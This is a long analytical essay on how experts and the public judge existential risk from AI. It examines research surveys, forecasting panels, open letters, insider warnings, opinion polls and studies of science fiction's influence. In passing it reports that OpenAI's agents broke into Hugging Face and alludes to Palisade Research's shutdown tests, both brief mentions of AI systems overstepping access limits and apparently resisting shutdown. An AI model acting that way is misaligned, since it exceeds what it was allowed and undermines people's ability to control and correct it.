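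Knowing more about today's AI systems may not resolve the main disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, agree on the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The host chose the guests, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

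Specialists in AI risk have relevant experience, but surveying them creates another problem, because people seldom take up such work unless they already think the risks are serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 of the 272 experts on the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The same problem appears in philosophy, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God but most other philosophers do not. Surveying AI researchers in general avoids this bias, but many of them will have given the risks little thought.

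Reporters often simply pick which experts to quote. Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that articles dismissing Musk and Hawking as outsiders kept quoting the same few researchers, such as Ng and LeCun. He replied with a list of worried AI researchers, but he also picked the names, so the list cannot show how common the worry is.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

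In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for taking its dates from surveys of AI researchers. He then ran his own survey, asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title for distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never".

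In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Etzioni counted 92.5% of the fellows as thinking superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable future. But the same answers mean that 75% of the fellows expected it eventually. Etzioni's evidence that experts were not worried included the answer of Stuart Russell, one of the experts best known for worrying about superintelligence. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", and he wrote a reply to the article with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Etzioni's headline also went beyond his question, which was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat.

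Dafoe and Russell added in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not addressed the book's explanation of the danger, which they said made it influential. This is a fair objection to any poll used as a rebuttal, because counting the people who reject an argument does not show what is wrong with it.

Etzioni was right to want a better sample, though. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed four groups, two of them at conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, and Slate Star Codex also complains that the sample had too many futurists. But another of the groups was the world's most cited living AI scientists, and they also strongly expected machines to be able to do most human professions sometime this century, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

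### Four rounds of one survey

The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and covers people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024. The date in the table is the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The last column shows their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

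| Round | Researchers | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | Different question |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019, found no significant change in the expected date since 2016. The date then moved twelve years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, and the shift suggests that it surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

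Every round also asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median probabilities were 20% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that by 2023 the median for "extremely good" had fallen to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%.

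Most of the researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the 2024 survey round, says that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. It also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something already happening.

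The 2024 answers are also dated, since researchers gave them a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample is drawn.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2024, respondents expected machines to be better at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should follow soon after the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a wider gap for 2023, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Different people answered the two questions. Those asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.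 AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Until someone can explain it, 2042 should not be treated as the field's forecast, because a slightly different question produced a date 56 years later.

The 2023 answers about extinction show a similar inconsistency. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers are robust, since every version gave a median of at least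 5%. Grace is right that most researchers do not put the risk near zero, but the wording alone can double the median.

"Catastrophe" is just as ambiguous. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But either more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe.

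Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow would also have answered 23% if she expected that share of her colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally made the same mistake in its own report and corrected it after criticism.

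### The people who did not reply

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analyzed the other 1,580. About half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Depending on how the people who didn't reply would have answered, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the low response rate leaves a lot of room for error.

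A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who think AI risk is nonsense may not bother to open a survey about it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the check cannot rule out the bias the commenter described, because nobody knows what the people who did not reply think about extinction. The response rate has also fallen in every round, so some of the change in results between rounds could come from a change in who answers.

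Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. The audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI was asked a slightly reworded version of the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure in 2023.

### What a median of 5% means

The 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction. The median doesn't mean that researchers agree on 5%. If nine researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%, the median would be 5%, because four answers are lower and four are higher. The mean would be about 16%, because a few large answers pull it up. Only one of the nine would have answered 5%, while two would see no chance of extinction and one would think it more likely than not.

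Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* was a typical headline. It leaves out disempowerment, which could happen without anybody dying. It also presents the middle of a wide range of guesses as a finding, although the article quotes the researchers' warning that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". People sometimes compare the figure to boarding an airplane with a 5% chance of crashing. The comparison shows that 5% is not small when the stakes are high, but the extinction figure, unlike a crash rate, cannot be based on a count of past cases.

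The median's rise to 10% in 2024 is also a smaller change than it seems. People favor round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of 1,489 people answered 10% or more, so the median would have stayed below 10% if a couple of dozen of them had given a lower figure.

Still, the survey refutes the claim that only cranks and outsiders take the danger seriously, unless the people who replied were very different from the rest of the field.

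### Forecasters and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and also superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that keeping the same panel lets researchers see individuals change their minds, which they can't do with a new sample each round.

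In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey required an AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. According to Wladawsky-Berger, company leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22% of 103 researchers said that AGI already existed. That poll was small and used a looser definition, but answers ranging from "already" to the middle of the century still show little agreement.

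In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at well under 1%. The 2026 panel instead considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. That is far less than extinction, so forecasts for it should be higher, and they are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' figures.

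The superforecasters have a strong general record, but their record on AI is poor. In 2022, their median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, while the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. So the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, had also underestimated AI more. That is a reason to give their low extinction figure less weight, though it does not prove the figure wrong.

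Some earlier experts expected human-level AI too soon. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected decades of predictions of human-level AI and found no clear difference between those of experts and non-experts. Both groups tended to predict that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Bridge engineers can learn from collapsed bridges, but AI researchers have had no failures of superintelligence to learn from, and might not be able to apply the lessons of the first one.

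### Four open letters

Unlike the people researchers choose to survey, the signers of an open letter select themselves. A letter shows that particular people will publicly sign a particular statement, but it has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw it and declined.

How much an open letter shows about expert opinion depends on its wording. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do", it said. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. Hardly anyone could object to it, which is why so many experts signed and why their signatures are little evidence of how worried they were.

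The institute's letter of March 2023, which Musk signed, was much more specific. It called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory paused. The early list of signatories included false names, and LeCun had to explain that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

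Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that Ng disputed, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), more than 350 experts and public figures signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. Altman had not signed the call for a pause, but he could accept this statement because it gave no probability, named no cause and did not call for him to stop anything.

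In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about how fast the industry should move. The letter adds to the surveys because its signatories work with systems that outsiders cannot yet examine, and belong to the group that AI Impacts probably undercounts. Unlike anonymous survey respondents, they may also hurt their chances of promotion by stating their views.

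An open letter, such as the one of March 2023, can't show how many of the signatories' colleagues disagree. Portfolio reports that researchers in 2024 were split almost evenly on the pace of development: 34% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed faster, 29% if it kept its current speed and 34% if it slowed down. Only 9% favored a much slower pace.

Co-authoring a paper shows a stronger commitment than signing a letter because it takes more work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among its co-authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the computer scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. This range partly answers the complaint about relevant expertise, because the subject needs more than one kind. But these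 people chose to write a paper together, so the list doesn't show how widely other experts share their views.

### Who gains from a warning

Ng's complaint that companies profit from frightening people is a reason to discount what Altman or Dario Amodei says about the power of their own products, but it is a weaker explanation for other people's warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. The company later let him keep his shares.

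Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a similar case. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is better evidence of that than his denial, which a marketer would also make. Coxon also claimed that many executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible, the opposite of Ng's accusation. Others then spoke up, including Paul Christiano, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

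Palisade Research, the nonprofit that ran the shutdown tests, published interviews that month with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that it found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

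Fame can also be a motive for warning about AI, and safety researchers have jobs partly because other people take the danger seriously. Skeptics such as Ng and LeCun have business interests too, and most people who make a career of AI have some reason to think well of it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than members of the public did. This makes the AI Impacts result harder to dismiss. Its respondents had chosen to work in the field, and their answers could not raise the value of anyone's shares, yet half of them put the chance of an extinction-level disaster at 10% or more.

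One finding fits the suspicion about companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and those at universities were more skeptical of explosive progress than those at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff may have believed their employers' marketing, or they may have seen more capable systems. Former employees can help us judge between these explanations, because they have seen the systems and no longer receive a salary from the companies. Coxon and Kokotajlo continued to warn after they left, though people who resign in protest are not a random sample.

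## What the public fears, and how that has changed

Pollsters rarely asked about AI before the 2010s, so the longest record of how people saw it comes from a newspaper. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to mid-2016. They found about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI's future and marked any hopes in it, such as better health care, and any concerns, such as people losing control of AI.

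Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Articles about AI became much more common after 2009, with optimistic and pessimistic ones increasing together. The worries changed more than the mood. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when companies had failed to deliver machines that could recognize objects or reason like a person. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s, and the fear that AI would take jobs had also grown sharply.

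The tripling is uncertain. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, about eight a year, so a few articles could change the figure for the 1980s a lot. They also counted a mention even if only one of the three workers marked it. They did not test this rule on loss of control. When they tested it on concern about military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but lost 41% of the genuine examples.

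They also defined loss of control with two examples from fiction, Skynet and *Ex Machina*. A review of *Ex Machina*, which opened in American cinemas in 2015, could therefore count as expressing fear about AI even if the reviewer only described the plot. New films probably do not explain the whole increase, because the newspaper's AI articles were most strongly associated with the keyword "science fiction" in the early 1990s, well before the recent increase.

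Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the workers' answers and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found the same upward trend, so it was not limited to the New York Times. But the program had learned the same definition, so it too might count a post that retells a film.

### What Britons thought before ChatGPT

Cave and colleagues asked people directly about their fears in a British survey published in 2019. Of the 1,078 respondents, only the 85% who had heard of AI judged Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. The table compares the two fears closest to the fear of general AI and the fear of unemployment.

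| | "Uprising" | "Obsolescence" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Computers might become more powerful than us | We might rely too much on machines, which replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socializing |
| Had heard of it | 44% | 55% |
| Concerned | 45% | 51% |
| Excited | 7% | 8% |
| Thought it likely | 30% | 35% |
| Thought it unlikely | 16% | 12% |

The gap between the two fears was small. The statement the researchers call "uprising" doesn't mention revolt, and a person could worry about very powerful computers without expecting them to disobey anyone. The other statement is also a poor measure of worry about jobs, because it includes friendship and social life. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that they mixed these up by mistake.

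They also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title is the term they were trying to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence about where the fear comes from, since nobody asked them where they got their ideas.

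### From 27% to 73%

In 2026 several American pollsters asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, and the share of respondents who seemed to fear it ranged from 27% to 73%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reported the highest figure, 73%, with 38% very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35% somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the poll with the lowest, 27%, which the magazine The Argument conducted among 3,008 registered voters. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, produced a similarly low figure.

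The Politico poll of September 2026 falls in between, with 63% seeing at least a moderate risk. The Blaze breaks that figure down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

Two YouGov polls from 2023 look like natural baselines. In April, YouGov questioned 20,810 American adults. In July, it polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported.

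| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | They were concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
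| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | They were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Quinnipiac's 73% can't be soundly compared with YouGov's 46% or with the 75% from July 2023, because each pollster asked something different. The first comparison would suggest that fear had risen sharply, and the second that it had not changed. Agreeing that AI "could eventually" be a threat is much easier than agreeing that extinction is likely. The 2026 figures are compatible if most Americans consider extinction a worrying possibility and about three in ten consider it likely or a high risk.

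The subject of a survey question affects the answers as much as its verb does. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. But University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which asked about AI in science and technology, found that 45% thought it would make life better for the average person and 35% thought worse. In the same survey, 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, which means that many respondents expected both.

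### Questions that pollsters repeated

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans, in the same words, whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, which makes its polls useful for measuring change. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the next summer, and was still 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of the increase therefore came in the first eight months or so after ChatGPT's release.

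Quinnipiac University's polls show a second increase. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, that share had risen to 55%, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% to 70%. In September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good, a change well within the margin of error.

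Other pollsters found a less regular pattern. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Research!America (2026), which promotes medical research, found that the share of Americans who see AI as a risk to their quality of life rose between 2020 and 2026. But Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Gallup's survey with Bentley University covers AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it, so people may have become more comfortable with AI at work while worrying more about AI in general.

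The Chapman University Survey of American Fears can't yet show whether fear of AI has risen, because 2026 was the first year it asked about AI, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. "AI harming the political process" ranked third and "AI hurting the economy" seventh. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026), the presenter asked whether AI was climbing the ranks of American fears and her colleague agreed, but a new question can enter a list near the top without anybody having become more afraid.

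Popular Science is not quite right either. Chapman's 2015 survey had asked about robots and artificial intelligence, and The Atlantic reported it under the headline "Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death". Those questions did not concern politics or the economy, so they don't provide a baseline for the new ones. The rank of third is also doubtful because, as Popular Science notes, the 3.8-point margin of error is too large to establish the order from third to tenth.

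By international standards, Americans are also unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share in the survey, compared with 16% in South Korea. Trust in government may partly explain these differences. Axios cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China and 70% in India but 49% in the United States. Confidence was only 47% in Japan, though, and people in China may hesitate to criticize their government to a pollster.

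### Jobs, politics and privacy

More people worry about other harms from AI than about extinction. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. A year earlier, in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 77% were concerned that people would use AI to stir up political chaos and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), 63% of the voters surveyed thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

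None of these worries depends on general AI. A narrow program that only recognizes faces or matches records can invade privacy. In *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and described a stream of self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, apparently treating a narrow system and a killer robot as parts of the same problem.

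Pollsters mostly do the same. In the poll that Theusch answered, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Someone could want human control because they fear superintelligence, or because they fear a program that rejects loan applications. According to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 67% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. That answer is just as ambiguous, since cars and social media have had such consequences too.

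The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, is an exception because it asked about expert-level and superhuman AI separately. 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they have shown it to be safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which is a reason to treat the result with caution. Wanting proof of safety is also not the same as being afraid, since most people would want the same proof for a new drug.

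In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. People were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%, which is still a large minority given that few people had heard of AI agents two years before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, also found more worry about misuse, although most respondents worried about AI acting on its own too.

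People can believe a catastrophe is likely without making it a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% thought it likely and also named AI. Most of the voters who named AI must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills. It is hard to know what the 25% meant by "likely". Some may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, and others may think they can do nothing about it. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% of Britons felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one of them explained, "that shit's out of the bottle now".

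People are also more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of employed Americans worried that it would make their own job obsolete. Polls find a similar pattern with crime and schools, which people often rate as worse in the country than in their own neighborhood. The gap suggests that fear of AI depends partly on what people hear about it and not only on what has happened to them.

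### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of Elon Musk's demon comparison complained that talk of AI killing everyone distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in a 2025 paper, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms". They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plan in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked everyone how concerned they were about various risks.

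The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction, so concern about present harms started high and had plenty of room to fall. With so many participants, the study would also probably have detected any large effect of the headlines distracting people from present harms.

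The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited space and time. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a senator who spends a month drafting a ban on superintelligence cannot spend that month on a law about welfare software like Robodebt. Participants also saw only a few headlines once, while a real reader might see such warnings every day for years. Critics who still believe that extinction warnings distract from other harms would do better to count newspaper pages, grants and hearings than to appeal to public worry.

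### Why the fear has grown

Journalists and pollsters offer many explanations. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) mentions lost jobs, misinformation, opposition to data centers and warnings from people in the industry, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Data centers made AI a local issue. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed one in their community, and most opponents cited electricity costs or water use. Distrust may also contribute, since by September 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

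The dates of the polls rule out a few of these explanations for particular increases. Expected harm in daily life rose by eleven points between April 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, so neither event can have caused that rise. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that respondents to the Chapman survey answered between April 7 and 21, also before both events. After both events, Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was no higher than in March. People may have ignored the news, or they may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life. Quinnipiac's published comparisons don't show which is true, because they include no earlier results for the question about human survival.

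Dates are much less useful when the possible causes overlap. Pew's fourteen-point increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, Musk and others called for a pause, and leading researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. Any of these could have caused the increase, and ChatGPT probably helped cause the other two.

The Politico poll has a similar problem, because its fieldwork began on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his call to slow down. Kommersant's *Politico* lists other alarming news from the same few days, including Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. The 63% may therefore be a temporary peak. But nobody had asked the same question the week before, so it may equally reflect what Americans had thought all year.

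Another popular explanation is that people fear AI more as they learn about it, which is how Research!America describes its results. Quinnipiac's March poll gives this some support. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. But Chapman's figures, as Gazzetta reports them, suggest the opposite. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46% feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Knowing about AI and using it may have different effects, or worried people may read more about AI and use it less. Both pollsters questioned people only once, so neither poll can show whether the fear came before or after the knowledge or use.

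Age may be the strongest clue to why fear has grown. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI cooled most among young adults in 2026, and in the Fox News poll worry among voters under 30 had risen by 13 points in two years, nearly twice the overall increase. Quinnipiac reports that 81% of the youngest generation of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the highest share of any generation. Young adults are also the most likely to be looking for a first job. Warnings about extinction reach everyone and would not obviously frighten a 25-year-old more than a 60-year-old, so worry about work better explains this part of the increase. This worry does not explain why a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction.

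## What stories about AI do to audiences and to AI systems

Many people think the public's fear of AI comes from movies. Paul Scharre, the defense analyst who warned about flawed autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. The Estonian defense think tank ICDS (2018) quotes his remark and agrees that science fiction has influenced the public. Supporters of autonomous weapons accuse campaigners for a ban of using Hollywood to scare people.

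Studies give little support to the idea that films explain the public fear of AI, though it is plausible, since nearly everybody knows the films and nobody has experience with a superintelligence. There is better evidence that text about AI, including fiction, affects how AI systems behave, because language models learn from it.

### Why viewing habits prove little

In a March 2020 survey of about 1,900 American adults, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch the genre (University of Delaware, *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, 2020). This difference does not show that watching science fiction, which includes hostile AIs such as HAL and Skynet, makes people more favorable to AI.

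A likelier explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch stories about it. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the same survey and compared people who were alike in sex, education, income, politics, reliance on technology and several other respects. Among such people, each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from zero.

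Statistical adjustments like this remove only the differences that researchers thought to measure. Random assignment is better because if chance decides who sees a frightening film, viewers and non-viewers should be alike in everything else. A later difference in their opinions then probably comes from the film. Asking the same people twice also helps researchers check whether fans become more afraid over time or started out different.

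Researchers have tested the effects of stories about AI by randomly assigning people only small exposures, such as a phrase, a picture or a reminder of films they have already seen, because they cannot run the ideal experiment of raising one group of children with stories about killer robots and another without them.

### "Killer robots"

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television shows they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half got the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so that it reminded them of the films, and the other half got it afterward. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

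In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter report that neither the phrase nor the reminder significantly affected opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just gone through the list of films. This happened only among the most devoted fans.

The study randomly assigned the phrase and the reminder, so it is a fair test of their effects. The fans' greater opposition is only a correlation, because people were not randomly assigned to be science fiction fans. The extra opposition among fans who saw the list first is better evidence of an effect, but it comes from a small part of the sample, where a chance result is more likely.

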